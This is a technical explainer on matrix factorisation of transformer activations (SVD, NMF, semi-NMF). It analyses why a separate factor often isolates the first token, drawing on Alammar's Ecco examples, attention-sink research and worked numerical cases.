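# Why matrix factorisations of transformer activations isolate the first token

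## What does it mean to factorise a transformer's activations?

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of a text, called a token, into a list of numbers and revise these lists layer by layer to predict what comes next. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are easy to record but hard to interpret because even a small model produces thousands of them for every token. They can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and thousands of columns. Matrix factorisation, one of the older ways to make such a table readable, replaces the columns with a handful of components that can be examined separately. When people factorise a transformer's activations, one component often responds only to the first token of the text, as Jay Alammar noticed in 2020 in models of the GPT-2 family.

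### A short text on its way through the model

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "The cat sat down" becomes four tokens. An embedding table then supplies a vector of fixed length for each token, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the version with 124 million parameters. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token stands, so the model needs a separate signal for order, called the positional encoding. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) writes the result for position i as xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding and pᵢ is the position vector. Llama, Meta's family of models, uses rotary encoding, which leaves the embedding unchanged and instead rotates two kinds of vector inside the attention block (the queries and keys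 described below) by an angle that depends on position. Two occurrences of the same token therefore enter the first layer as identical vectors in a Llama model but as different vectors in GPT-2.

The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for a single block as

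H_new = H + F(norm(H)),

where H is the table of vectors, one row per position, and F is whatever the block computes. The block adds its output to H and overwrites nothing. This running total is the residual stream. The "norm" in the formula is layer normalisation, which rescales every row to a standard size before the block reads it. Llama's version multiplies a row h of d numbers by √d/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the row. A row (3, 4) and a row (300, 400) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13), so the block receives the same input in either case. GPT-2 also subtracts the row's mean, but the effect on size is much the same.

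Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention block contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The score from position i to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The causal mask then adds −∞ to the scores for positions after i. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the resulting weights add up to 1 and positions after i get a weight of exactly zero. The head's output at position i is the average of the value vectors under these weights.

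For "sat", a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "The", 0.1 on "cat" and 0.2 on "sat" itself. The mask lets "The" attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the text.

The feed-forward block handles each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The 3,072 numbers after the nonlinearity are the feed-forward neurons. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, though its output can be as low as about −0.17. In Llama's gated feed-forward block, each neuron is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative.

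### What one can record

An activation matrix has one row per token position and one column per neuron or channel. A channel is a single coordinate of the residual stream. Even a single text gives several such matrices at one layer.

| Recorded quantity | Where an analyst reads it | Columns in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | After a block has added its output | 768 |
| Feed-forward neurons | Inside the feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity | 3,072 |
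| Attention output | The vector that the attention block adds to the stream | 768 |
| Keys or values | Inside one attention head | 64 per head |

Activations taken from different parts of a transformer form different matrices, and a cause that affects one need not affect another. Suppose the first position's row in the residual stream is a hundred times as long as any other row. A factorisation that minimises squared error on that matrix will mostly fit that row. The neuron activations in the next feed-forward block may have no such outlier, because normalisation removes the extra length before the row reaches the block. The block still receives the row's direction, and an unusual direction may or may not produce unusual neuron activations.

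There is some direct evidence that two matrices from the same layer can differ in content. In *Ecco*, a paper about his open-source library for inspecting language models, Alammar (2021) trained linear classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of BERT, an earlier transformer. At layer 3, accuracy was 94.7 per cent on the hidden states (his term for the vectors that come out of each layer) and 84.7 per cent on the feed-forward neurons. At layer 5, the figures were 94.8 and 94.6. BERT has no causal mask and normalises at a different point from GPT-2, so the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to GPT-2. Still, the result shows that a finding about one matrix needs checking before anyone applies it to another from the same layer.

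Analysts also choose how many layers to include in the table. Alammar's illustration of the method places six layers of 3,072 neurons side by side, for a total of 18,432, and a component of such a table can involve neurons from several layers.

### Factorising the matrix

Call the activation matrix X, with T positions and d columns. The methods that matter here all approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices,

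X ≈ SP,

where S has T rows and k columns, P has k rows and d columns, and k is a small number that the analyst picks. Each row of P is a pattern over neurons. The matching column of S lists how strongly that pattern is present at each position. A pattern together with its strengths is a factor, and the methods differ in what they allow S and P to contain.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) puts no restriction on signs. It factorises X exactly as UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values in descending order. Keeping only the k largest singular values and the matching columns of U and V gives S = UΣ and P = Vᵀ. No other S and P with k components have a smaller squared error. This error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

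Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD computed after subtracting each column's mean, so it describes how each position's activations differ from the average over positions rather than the raw values themselves.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the squared error ‖X − SP‖² while requiring every entry of S and P to be zero or more. It makes sense only if X has no negative entries either. NMF has no closed-form solution, so an algorithm starts from a guess and improves S and P in turn. Different starting guesses can give different factorisations.

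Semi-NMF still requires S to be non-negative but lets P have any signs, so X can have any signs too. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced it partly through its connection to clustering. If each row of S must have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, then each position belongs to exactly one group, the rows of P are the group averages, and the problem is k-means clustering. Allowing any non-negative entries in S gives semi-NMF. A factor can therefore be seen as a soft group of positions, and a first-position factor as a group with one member.

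A made-up example with three neurons shows how to read the output. The left half of the table is the activation matrix, and the right half gives the strengths that NMF and SVD can assign with k = 2.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | NMF factor A | NMF factor B | SVD component 1 | SVD component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
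| sat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| down | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The NMF patterns are (2, 0, 1) for factor A and (0, 1, 1) for factor B. The reconstructed row for "The" is three times A plus one times B, which gives (6, 1, 4). Factor B is present at every position. Factor A has strength 3 at the first position and zero at all others, so it is a first-position factor. It involves mainly neuron 1 and, to a lesser degree, neuron 3.

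The SVD reproduces the same table just as exactly, from the patterns (2, 1, 2)/3 and (−2, 2, 1)/3, and neither of its components isolates the first position. Component 1 is strongest there but present at every token. Component 2 has a negative strength at "The", which means that it takes away part of what component 1 put in. So even on four rows of numbers, whether the first token gets a component to itself depends on the method as well as on the activations. (On real data it also depends on how large and how distinctive the first row is.)

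In the NMF columns, doubling a pattern and halving its strengths leaves the product unchanged, so the strengths of two factors can be compared only after the analyst has fixed the scale of the patterns. The factorisation is not unique even apart from scale. One could take (6, 1, 4) itself as the pattern of factor A, with strengths 1, 0, 0, 0, and set factor B's strength at "The" to 0. Factor A would still be active only at the first position, but its list of neurons would change.

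Analysts like non-negative factors roughly because of the contrast between the two halves of the table. Contributions can only be added, so a factor with a high strength at some token is part of how the product rebuilds that token's row, and no other factor's strength can turn negative to cancel it. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) gives this as the reason for choosing semi-NMF and traces the idea to Lee and Seung (1999), who found that non-negativity encourages a decomposition into parts. Analysts read a factor by listing the tokens where its strength is highest. One of the paper's factors in Llama 3.1 has its highest strengths on forms of the word "resonate". Alammar's ten-factor NMF of a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* contained a factor that seemed to follow pronouns.

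Semi-NMF can be nearly as accurate as the SVD. In a worked example of five rows and seven columns, Ding and colleagues report a residual of 0.27940 for the SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF. But this is a single tiny matrix with two obvious clusters, so it gives little reason to expect such a close match on neurons in general.

Plain NMF requires non-negative data, but nearly everything one can record in a transformer has negative entries, including the residual stream and, to a slight degree, GPT-2's neurons. Using NMF therefore means first clipping the negative values to zero or shifting them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the data. They note that work on neural network activations has mostly turned to semi-NMF for this reason. In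 semi-NMF, the strengths must still be non-negative, but the patterns can have entries of either sign, so two factors may cancel each other on a particular neuron, which plain NMF rules out. Shafran and colleagues also add a step that is not part of semi-NMF, making their patterns sparse by keeping only the largest entries of each and setting the rest to zero.

None of these methods reruns the model. A factor summarises activations the model has already produced, and it can be neat even if the model doesn't use it. To find out whether the model depends on a factor, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

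### Sinks, massive activations and the BOS token

Three terms come up whenever researchers discuss the first position, and they refer to different things.

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from later positions whatever its content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, count such a position as a sink only if its token also carries little information. Sinks appear in the attention weights, which form a table of positions by positions and are not an activation matrix of the kind described above.

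A massive activation is a single very large value in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Their definition covers only the residual stream, not intermediate values inside the blocks, so a feed-forward neuron's activation cannot count as massive, however large it is.

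The BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token is a special token that some models place before the text. It isn't always in the first position. As *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes, developers usually join their training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of fixed length, so a sequence can begin in the middle of a document unless someone deliberately puts the BOS token at the start. Papers sometimes use "BOS" loosely to mean the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues, for instance, use the name "BOS-attention metric" for a measure of attention to position 1, whichever token is there.

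## What was observed at the first position?

*Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, an illustrated article by Alammar from 2020, mentions the first-position factor only briefly, in figure captions. Alammar wanted to show which neurons of a GPT-2-type model respond to which parts of a text. He first plotted the raw activations of one layer while the model continued the sequence "1, 2, 3". Most neurons were inactive at any given token, so he grouped them with k-means, and some groups fired mainly for digits and others for commas. He still found the picture too noisy and moved on to matrix factorisation, following earlier work by Chris Olah and colleagues on image models. He tried PCA first but preferred NMF because the negative values in a PCA component of neuron firings are hard to interpret.

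Most of his examples use DistilGPT2, a six-layer model that Hugging Face trained to imitate GPT-2 small. The 18,432 columns in his illustration of the method are the feed-forward neurons from all six of the model's layers.

### How Ecco computes the factors

Alammar's library, Ecco, does the whole computation. Ecco's *Language Model* page, part of the library's documentation, prints the code that runs the model and records the feed-forward neurons, in every layer unless the user names particular ones. Ecco's *NMF* page prints the rest. The code joins the chosen layers end to end, so that each position has one long list of neurons. It then sets every negative value to zero, which changes no single entry by much because GELU's negative outputs are so small. The table then goes to the NMF routine of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, which starts from a random guess and runs for at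 most 500 iterations. The default number of factors is ten. (Anyone who wants only some of the layers should give both bounds of the range. If the upper bound is missing, the printed code uses the number of texts where it needs the number of layers.)

This code does not first subtract an average or scale the activations at each position to a common size. A position with unusually strong activations therefore contributes more to the squared error than the others.

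The random guess always comes from the same seed. Two people who factorise the same table with the same software should therefore get the same factors, but their agreement is little evidence that another starting guess would produce them too. Alammar reports no runs with other seeds. The documentation describes the current library, and an earlier version may have produced the 2020 figures.

Reading the plots takes some care when the model has written part of the text itself. A transformer produces each new token from the activations at the position before it. Ecco plots a prompt token with the activations at its own position, but a generated token with the activations that produced it, one position earlier. So a factor that peaks on generated commas is active while the model is reading a number. This complication doesn't affect the first token, which is always part of the prompt. Its plotted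 value is the response to the token itself. (With a prompt of a single token, Ecco would draw that value twice, and a first-position factor would seem to cover two tokens.)

### The examples

In the counting example, the prompt "1, 2, 3" was five tokens long, and DistilGPT2 generated thirty more, continuing the count correctly to 18. The model never processes the last token it generates, so the activation matrix has 34 rows, one for each position it processed.

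Alammar first used two factors. One was active when the model produced a number and the other when it produced a comma. The number factor involved 5,449 neurons and the comma factor 8,542, with 4,365 in both. Two factors can therefore respond to quite different tokens and still share most of the smaller one's neurons, in this case four-fifths.

Alammar then factorised the same activations into five factors. The comma factor was still there, while the number factor had split into three, for the start, middle and end of the sequence. The fifth factor was active only at the first token. He added that this factor was common across various factorisations of GPT-2. Because both runs used the same activations, whatever distinguishes the first position was already in the matrix during the two-factor run, but two factors were too few to show it separately.

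The next text whose factors he described is a wiki page in XML, a format that marks up text with tags such as "<title>". He asked for ten factors. One was active on line breaks, one on indentation, one on tag names, and several on different brackets. He called another "the large factor focusing on the first token", without defining "large", and said it is common to GPT-2 models.

The XML example doesn't cleanly separate the effect of position from that of token identity. The text's first token is "<", and another factor responds to the "<" characters that open tags. But GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for "<" and a different one for "<" with a space before it. The later opening tags are mostly indented, so the first "<" is probably not the same token as the others.

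Alammar's last example is the passage from *Notes from Underground*, which is roughly 300 tokens long. He factorised only layer 0, the first layer of the model. Three of the ten factors were active in particular regions of the text (beginning, middle and end), five followed parts of speech such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, and one followed commas. The tenth was the first-token factor. Only one attention block acts before the neurons of layer 0, so the cause of this factor, at least in this passage, must already be present by then.

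| Text | First token | Factors | What Alammar reports about the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting sequence | 1 | 2 | No separate factor |
| List of countries | 1 | 4 | No mention; each factor goes with producing a certain type of token |
| Counting sequence | 1 | 5 | Its own factor |
| List of EU countries | The | 6 | No description of any factor |
| XML page | < | 10 | Its own factor, described as large |
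| Dostoevsky passage, layer 0 only | Now | 10 | Its own factor |

Alammar reports a first-token factor in every example he describes with five to ten factors, and in neither of the two with fewer. When he raised the number for the Dostoevsky passage to eighteen and beyond, he named only the added factors, such as ones for adverbs and partial tokens, so the first-token factor may well have remained. The sample is small, and the examples differ in more than the number of factors. The counting sequence is the only example for which he shows two factorisations of the same activations, one without a first-token factor and one with it.

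All three texts with a reported first-token factor begin with an ordinary token, because GPT-2's tokenizer does not add a beginning-of-sequence token by default and Ecco passes the tokenised prompt straight to the model. So the factor doesn't depend on a special token at the start.

The evidence is otherwise rather thin. Alammar shows the strengths of each factor as a small line graph and gives no figures. "Only on that token" is therefore a reading of a graph, and it's hard to know how close to zero the factor stays on other tokens, or how much larger the reconstruction error would be without it. His claim that the factor is common to GPT-2 models also goes beyond his examples, since DistilGPT2 is the only model he names when discussing a factorisation. He may well have seen the factor in larger versions, but he doesn't show them.

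He also factorised each text separately, so the first-token factors of the counting sequence and the XML page could consist of different neurons. The article doesn't compare them. On the project's discussion page, one reader asked more generally whether the groups of neurons are stable across many inputs. Ecco's code can put several texts into one matrix, which allows a simple check. If the same neurons are responsible each time, a single factor should be active at the first token of every text.

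Another reader asked on the same page why NMF always produces a factor for the first token and only that token. The question repeats the wording of Alammar's caption almost exactly, so the reader may have relied only on the article, though "always" might mean they had tried other texts and found the factor each time. I therefore don't count the question as a replication.

### Factors for the beginning, middle and end

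Alammar did offer an explanation for the factors that cover whole regions of a text. In the 2020 article, he reasoned that positional encodings are a model's only signal about token order, so these factors must reflect neurons that keep track of order. He wrote that further work was needed to decide whether the neurons respond to the positional signal directly or to something the attention block does to the vectors beforehand. He was less cautious in the 2021 Ecco paper, where he described the same factors, in the caption to the Dostoevsky example, as a sign of neurons "sensitive to positional encodings".

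The premise is too strong for GPT-2 because the causal mask also carries information about order. The tenth token can attend to ten positions and the first only to one. In the counting sequence, the numbers also grow as the text goes on, so a factor for the end of the sequence could instead be a factor for large numbers. This alternative is fairly plausible because Alammar's k-means analysis of the same task describes a group of neurons whose activations rise as the number increases. The Dostoevsky passage has no such steady progression, so its regional factors are better evidence of sensitivity to position.

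Neither version of the explanation covers the first-token factor. The 2020 article lists this factor separately from the one for the beginning of the text and gives no cause for it, and the main text of the 2021 paper doesn't mention it. The 2021 paper recommends treating visualisations as a starting point for hypotheses that researchers can test and falsify, and it seems right to treat the captions the same way.

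### Other models and other methods

The closest later work is the semi-NMF study by Shafran and colleagues, who also factorised feed-forward neurons. They used 100 to 400 factors per layer on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They reported no first-position factor in their main text.

This is weak evidence that the factor was absent, because their evaluation looks for factors with a recognisable topic. For each factor, they gave the inputs with the highest strengths to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to describe the pattern. They then generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. In each sentence they took the token whose activations best matched the factor's pattern, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged these best matches over each set. The factor's score is

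log(average for fitting sentences / average for neutral sentences).

Suppose a factor matches the first position of any text with a similarity of 0.8 and matches everything else poorly. Its best match is then 0.8 in every sentence, whether fitting or neutral, so its score is log(0.8/0.8) = 0. A factor that cleanly picks out the first position would therefore appear to fail this test. More than three-quarters of the factors scored above zero across the layers and models, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that noise or layer-specific biases may explain the negative scores. First-position factors could be among the low scorers unnoticed, provided that the data included first positions.

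Their set-up also differs from Alammar's in ways that could change the result. They factorised activations from many texts together, so a first-position factor would have to cover the first token of each text. They kept the negative activations that Ecco sets to zero, and they limited each pattern to a small share of the neurons.

Dictionary learning, a related family of methods, describes each activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a larger learned set. According to Shafran and colleagues, Yun and colleagues applied an NMF-based version to transformer embeddings across layers in 2021 and used the results mainly for linguistic analysis. In that one-sentence description, Shafran and colleagues do not say whether any of the patterns belonged to the first position.

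The same goes for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. Shafran and colleagues compare their factors with several of these, but they score the features for topic and effect on generated text and don't sort them by position, so the comparison doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders learn a feature for the first token. Alammar's three examples cover only NMF on the neurons of GPT-2-type models, and extending them to other methods would require checking the strengths at each position.

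## When does one position get a factor of its own?

The input to SVD or NMF is a table of numbers that doesn't mark which row came first in the text or what the model later does with that row. Shuffling the rows would shuffle the strengths of the best factors in the same way. So whether one position gets its own factor depends on how its row compares with the others, and we can work out the conditions from arithmetic alone.

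### What a factor saves

The squared error of a factorisation is a sum over positions,

‖X − SP‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − sᵢP‖²,

where xᵢ is the row of position i and sᵢ is its list of strengths. A position with a strength of zero in every factor adds its whole squared norm to the error. Doubling the length of a row quadruples that amount, so one long row can outweigh many short ones.

Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no approximation with k factors has a lower squared error than the truncated SVD, and Mirsky extended the result to a wider class of error measures in 1960, as *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) recounts. The theorem determines the product SP but not the factors, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between S and P leaves the product unchanged. De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020) note in *Deep Matrix Factorizations* that the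 new factors would most likely have a rather different interpretation. SVD removes this freedom by requiring perpendicular components, and NMF reduces it by forbidding negative entries.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and a text has six tokens: a first token, three commas and two digits.

| Positions | Activations of each | Squared norm of the group | The same after rescaling every row to length 1 |
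|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (0, 0, 6) | 36 | 1 |
| Three commas | (2, 0, 0) | 12 | 3 |
| Two digits | (0, 2, 0) | 8 | 2 |

Each group uses its own neuron, so SVD and NMF have the same best factors here, and each factor reduces the error by the squared norm of one group. With k = 1, the best factor covers the first token and leaves an error of 20. With k = 2, the factors cover the first token and the commas, leaving an error of 8 from the digits. After rescaling, the first factor covers the commas and the second covers the digits, so the first token gets a factor only at k = 3.

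### The condition for a separate factor

Let E(k) be the smallest error that k factors can reach on all positions except the first. An analyst who spends all k factors on those positions ends up with a total error of E(k) + r, where r is the squared distance from the first row to the nearest combination of the k patterns. An analyst who reserves one factor for the first row fits that row exactly and has an error of E(k − 1) on the rest. The best fit can therefore include a separate factor for the first position only if

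r ≥ E(k − 1) − E(k).

The left side is the error that the other factors leave at the first position. The right side is how much one more factor would reduce the error at the other positions. In the example with k = 2, r is 36 and the reduction is 8. After rescaling, r is 1 and the reduction is 2.

When strengths can have any sign, r equals M sin²φ, where M is the squared norm of the first row and φ is the angle between that row and the nearest combination of the other patterns. The row's size and direction both matter. If the first token had activations (6, 0, 0), M would still be 36, but the row would point the same way as the commas' rows. One factor would fit both perfectly, with a strength of 6 at the first token and 2 at each comma, and r would be zero. If the first token had activations (0, 0, 1), its row would have its own direction but would be so short that its factor would come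 after the ones for commas and digits.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because one pattern can be a compromise between two groups. Suppose the first token has activations (4, 0, 3), which partly overlap with those of the commas. Separate patterns for commas and digits leave r = 9 at this token, slightly more than the 8 that a second factor removes elsewhere. But the best two-factor fit, with a total error of only about 3.2, doesn't isolate the token. One factor covers the digits, and the other has the pattern (0.90, 0, 0.44). In a plot, this second factor would peak at the first token, with a strength of 4.9, and have smaller bumps of 1.8 at the commas.

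When the first row is perpendicular to all the others, combining its direction with theirs in one component does not improve the fit. A rank-k SVD therefore gives the first row its own component if its squared norm, M, exceeds the k-th largest squared singular value of the remaining rows. This threshold falls as k rises, so a smaller M is enough when more factors are used.

This fits Alammar's counting sequence, where the first token had no factor of its own at k = 2 but did at k = 5. It also says something about the size of the effect. If the part of the first row that the other patterns cannot fit had dwarfed everything else in that matrix, two factors would have been enough to show it. (This assumes that the NMF routine came close to the best fit, which it does not guarantee.)

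### One very long row

The extreme case has a precise form. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on the largest singular value σ₁ of a matrix with one prominent row. They apply it to the residual stream, but the proof holds for any matrix. Let M be the squared norm of the first row x₁, R the sum of the squared norms of all other rows, and θᵢ the angle between x₁ and xᵢ. The alignment

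α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, summed over all rows except the first,

lies between 0, when every other row is perpendicular to the first, and 1, when every other row is parallel to it. Theorem 1 states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof uses the fact that the largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over unit vectors v, where ‖Xv‖² is the sum of the squared dot products of v with the rows. If v points along the first row, that row contributes M, and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, for a total of αR from the other rows. The maximum is at least the value at this v, so the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR.

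The corollaries follow from the fact that all the squared singular values add up to M + R. Writing c for M/R, the top component's share of the total is at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1),

and the top squared singular value is at least (c + α)/(1 − α) times the sum of all the others. The third corollary concerns entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread over the components. It is zero if one component holds everything and log n if n components hold equal shares. Given a top share of at least p, the entropy is at most

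−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(n − 1),

where n is the number of non-zero singular values. This is the case in which the remainder is spread perfectly evenly.

Suppose one position has a norm of 3,000 and 34 others each have a norm of 100. Then M is 9,000,000 and R is 340,000, so even with α = 0 the top component holds at least 96 per cent of the total squared norm. With natural logarithms, the entropy is at most about 0.28, compared with a maximum of 3.56 for 35 components.

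In this example the top component is also a first-position factor. Its strength at any other position cannot exceed that position's norm, which is 100. Its strength at the first position is at least 2,943, because the other rows contribute at most 340,000 to σ₁². Its strength at every other position is therefore less than 3.5 per cent of its strength at the first, whatever directions the rows have.

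A large top share doesn't always mean that the top component isolates one position. In the three-neuron example, the top component holds 64 per cent of the total. If the first token has activations (6, 0, 0) instead, the share rises to 86 per cent because α goes from 0 to 0.6, but the component now covers the commas as well. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the strengths as well as the measured singular value.

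The theorem covers the case of a single row with a large norm. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that when several rows have large norms, the matrix can be approximated with at most as many components as there are such rows. If those rows all point in the same direction, one component captures them all, and a factor that seemed to belong to the first position would also be active at the positions of the other large rows.

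### Length, batches and averages

R grows with every token but M comes from a single row, so the guaranteed share falls as the text gets longer. If the other rows keep a norm of 100, it falls from 96 per cent at 35 positions to 75 per cent at 301 and 50 per cent at 901. In long texts, though, the actual share can be far higher than the guarantee. If 9,000 other rows have their squared norm spread evenly over the 768 channels of GPT-2 small's residual stream, their total is ten times the first row's squared norm, but in any one direction they have only about 117,000, compared with the first row's 9,000,000. A long text therefore moves the first position to a later factor only if the other tokens repeat a few patterns, as they do in the three-neuron example. With five times as many commas and digits but still one first token, the first token's squared norm is 36 and the other two groups have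 60 and 40, so isolating the first token takes k = 3.

Joining five short texts into one matrix gives it five first tokens. If their rows are identical, they total 180, compared with 60 for the commas and 40 for the digits, and one factor covers all five first positions. If each first token uses a different neuron, they form five separate groups of 36, each with a smaller total than the commas or the digits.

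Real first rows will be somewhere in between. A formula from *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates the two parts. It writes the vector at position t of text c as

h = μ + posₜ + ctx_c + resid,

where μ is the mean over all texts and positions, posₜ is the amount by which the mean at position t differs from μ, ctx_c is the corresponding difference for text c, and resid is whatever remains. Over C texts, the first rows have a total squared norm of C‖μ + pos₁‖² plus the squared norms of their individual deviations, ctx_c + resid. The first term lies in a single direction and grows with every added text. The deviations may be scattered over many directions, in which case a few factors will mostly miss them.

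Subtracting the overall mean, as PCA does, sounds as if it should remove a dominant row, but it hardly touches one. According to Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, the centred matrix X̄ satisfies

X̄ᵀX̄ = XᵀX − T x̄x̄ᵀ,

where x̄ is the mean row and T is the number of rows. If one row has squared norm M and all the others are zero, the mean is that row divided by T, so centring removes only M/T. With 35 positions, that is less than 3 per cent. A pattern that is equally strong at every position disappears entirely. In the three-neuron example, centring takes the first token's neuron from 36 to 30 but the commas' neuron from 12 to 6, and the first token's neuron ends up with a larger share of the total than before.

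Kim and You also examine the common belief that the first component of an uncentred matrix is just the mean. They show that centred and uncentred data have the same patterns if the top centred component is parallel to the mean. This holds when there is a single outlier, because the mean then points towards it. An analyst who discards the first component as "only the mean" may therefore be discarding the first position.

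Subtracting a separate mean for each position, computed over many texts, is much more drastic. It removes μ + posₜ from every row and leaves only the deviations. If the first row is the same in every text, nothing of it survives. If it has a norm of about 3,000 but varies by 300 from text to text, the remainder has a squared norm of 90,000, still nine times that of an ordinary row of norm 100. (With a single text, each row is its own mean, and the whole matrix becomes zero.)

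### What non-negativity changes

*Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) notes that the truncated SVD is no longer the right answer once the factors must be non-negative. NMF matches the SVD's error in the three-neuron example because no two groups share a neuron. In real activations the rows overlap, so the two methods can treat a distinctive row quite differently.

For a non-negative matrix, the first SVD component has no negative entries except in degenerate cases. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gives this as a consequence of the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Every later pattern must be perpendicular to the first, and two non-negative patterns are perpendicular only if they have no neurons in common. So where rows overlap, the later patterns mix signs and act as corrections to the first. This is why the SVD of "The cat sat down" failed to isolate "The".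 To get a nearly clean SVD component, a position needs either a very long row or neurons that are inactive at the other positions. NMF doesn't require patterns to be perpendicular, so a position with a moderately long row can get its own factor even if it shares some neurons with the others.

The ban on negative strengths also makes a row harder to fit with other rows' patterns. Suppose the patterns are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the first row is (6, 0). If negative strengths are allowed, the row is exactly four times the first pattern minus twice the second, so r = 0. If they aren't, the best fit is 2.4 times the first pattern, or (4.8, 2.4), and r = 7.2. Semi-NMF has the same restriction on strengths, so both NMF and semi-NMF probably produce first-position factors more often than SVD does on the same matrix.

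These factors are less well determined, however. Gillis gives an example that amounts to four positions with activations (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Three factors can reproduce them exactly in two ways. If the patterns are the activations at the first three positions, the first position has a factor that is also active at the fourth position, at half strength, and nowhere else. If each pattern is a single neuron, every factor is active at three of the four positions. The error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

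Finding the best NMF is also NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every matrix. Improving S and P in turn makes each step easy, but the procedure can stop before reaching the best fit. In the three-neuron example with k = 2, suppose the starting patterns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The best strength for the first token is then zero in both factors. Given those strengths, the best patterns are the same two. The algorithm stays at an error of 36, although 8 is possible, and the first token has no factor.

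A random start with no exact zeros would almost certainly escape this trap. But *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) calls initialisation critical because different algorithms can reach different local minima. Gillis mentions running several starts and keeping the best result, whereas Ecco uses a single fixed seed. NNDSVD instead builds the start from the SVD and, according to *Initialization for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), involves no randomness. If one row dominates the matrix, the top SVD component is nearly that row, so NMF would begin with a factor for the first position. Repeated runs would give the same answer, but this wouldn't show that it is the best one.

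Some algorithms favour long rows by design. The successive projection algorithm, which Gillis also describes, assumes that a few rows are pure examples of the patterns. It picks the longest row, removes that row's direction from all the others, and repeats. In the three-neuron example, it starts with the first token's row. It would do the same if the text had a thousand commas, because it compares single rows, regardless of how often a pattern occurs.

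### Outliers and other measures of error

Statisticians usually regard a lone row that takes over a factor as a nuisance. *Truncated Cauchy Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes ordinary NMF as non-robust because large errors dominate a sum of squares. One remedy, which it credits to Kong and colleagues, is the L2,1 loss,

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − sᵢP‖,

which adds up the distances without squaring them. In the three-neuron example, leaving out the first token then costs 6, leaving out the commas costs 3 × 2 = 6, and leaving out the digits costs 4. The first token's threefold advantage over the commas has become a tie. For the position of norm 3,000 among 34 of norm 100, the comparison changes from 9,000,000 against 340,000 to 3,000 against 3,400.

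How much the L2,1 loss protects against outliers depends on the number of factors. In *Outlier Regularization for Vector Data and L21 Norm Robustness*, Jiang and Ding (2017) argue that an outlier's distance hardly matters under this loss. They got exactly the same result on two toy datasets that differed in where the outliers lay, though they add that outliers still have a small influence. But distance can be unimportant only while the fit leaves the outlier out, and a long enough row can still get its own factor. In the three-neuron example, a single L2,1 factor goes to the commas if the first token has a length of 5, but to the first token if its length is 7, because leaving that token out would then add more to the loss than leaving out the commas.

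A capped loss, which stops counting a row's error beyond some threshold, would prevent this. *Truncated Cauchy Non-negative Matrix Factorization* attributes the idea to Gao and colleagues but says the threshold is hard to choose in practice.

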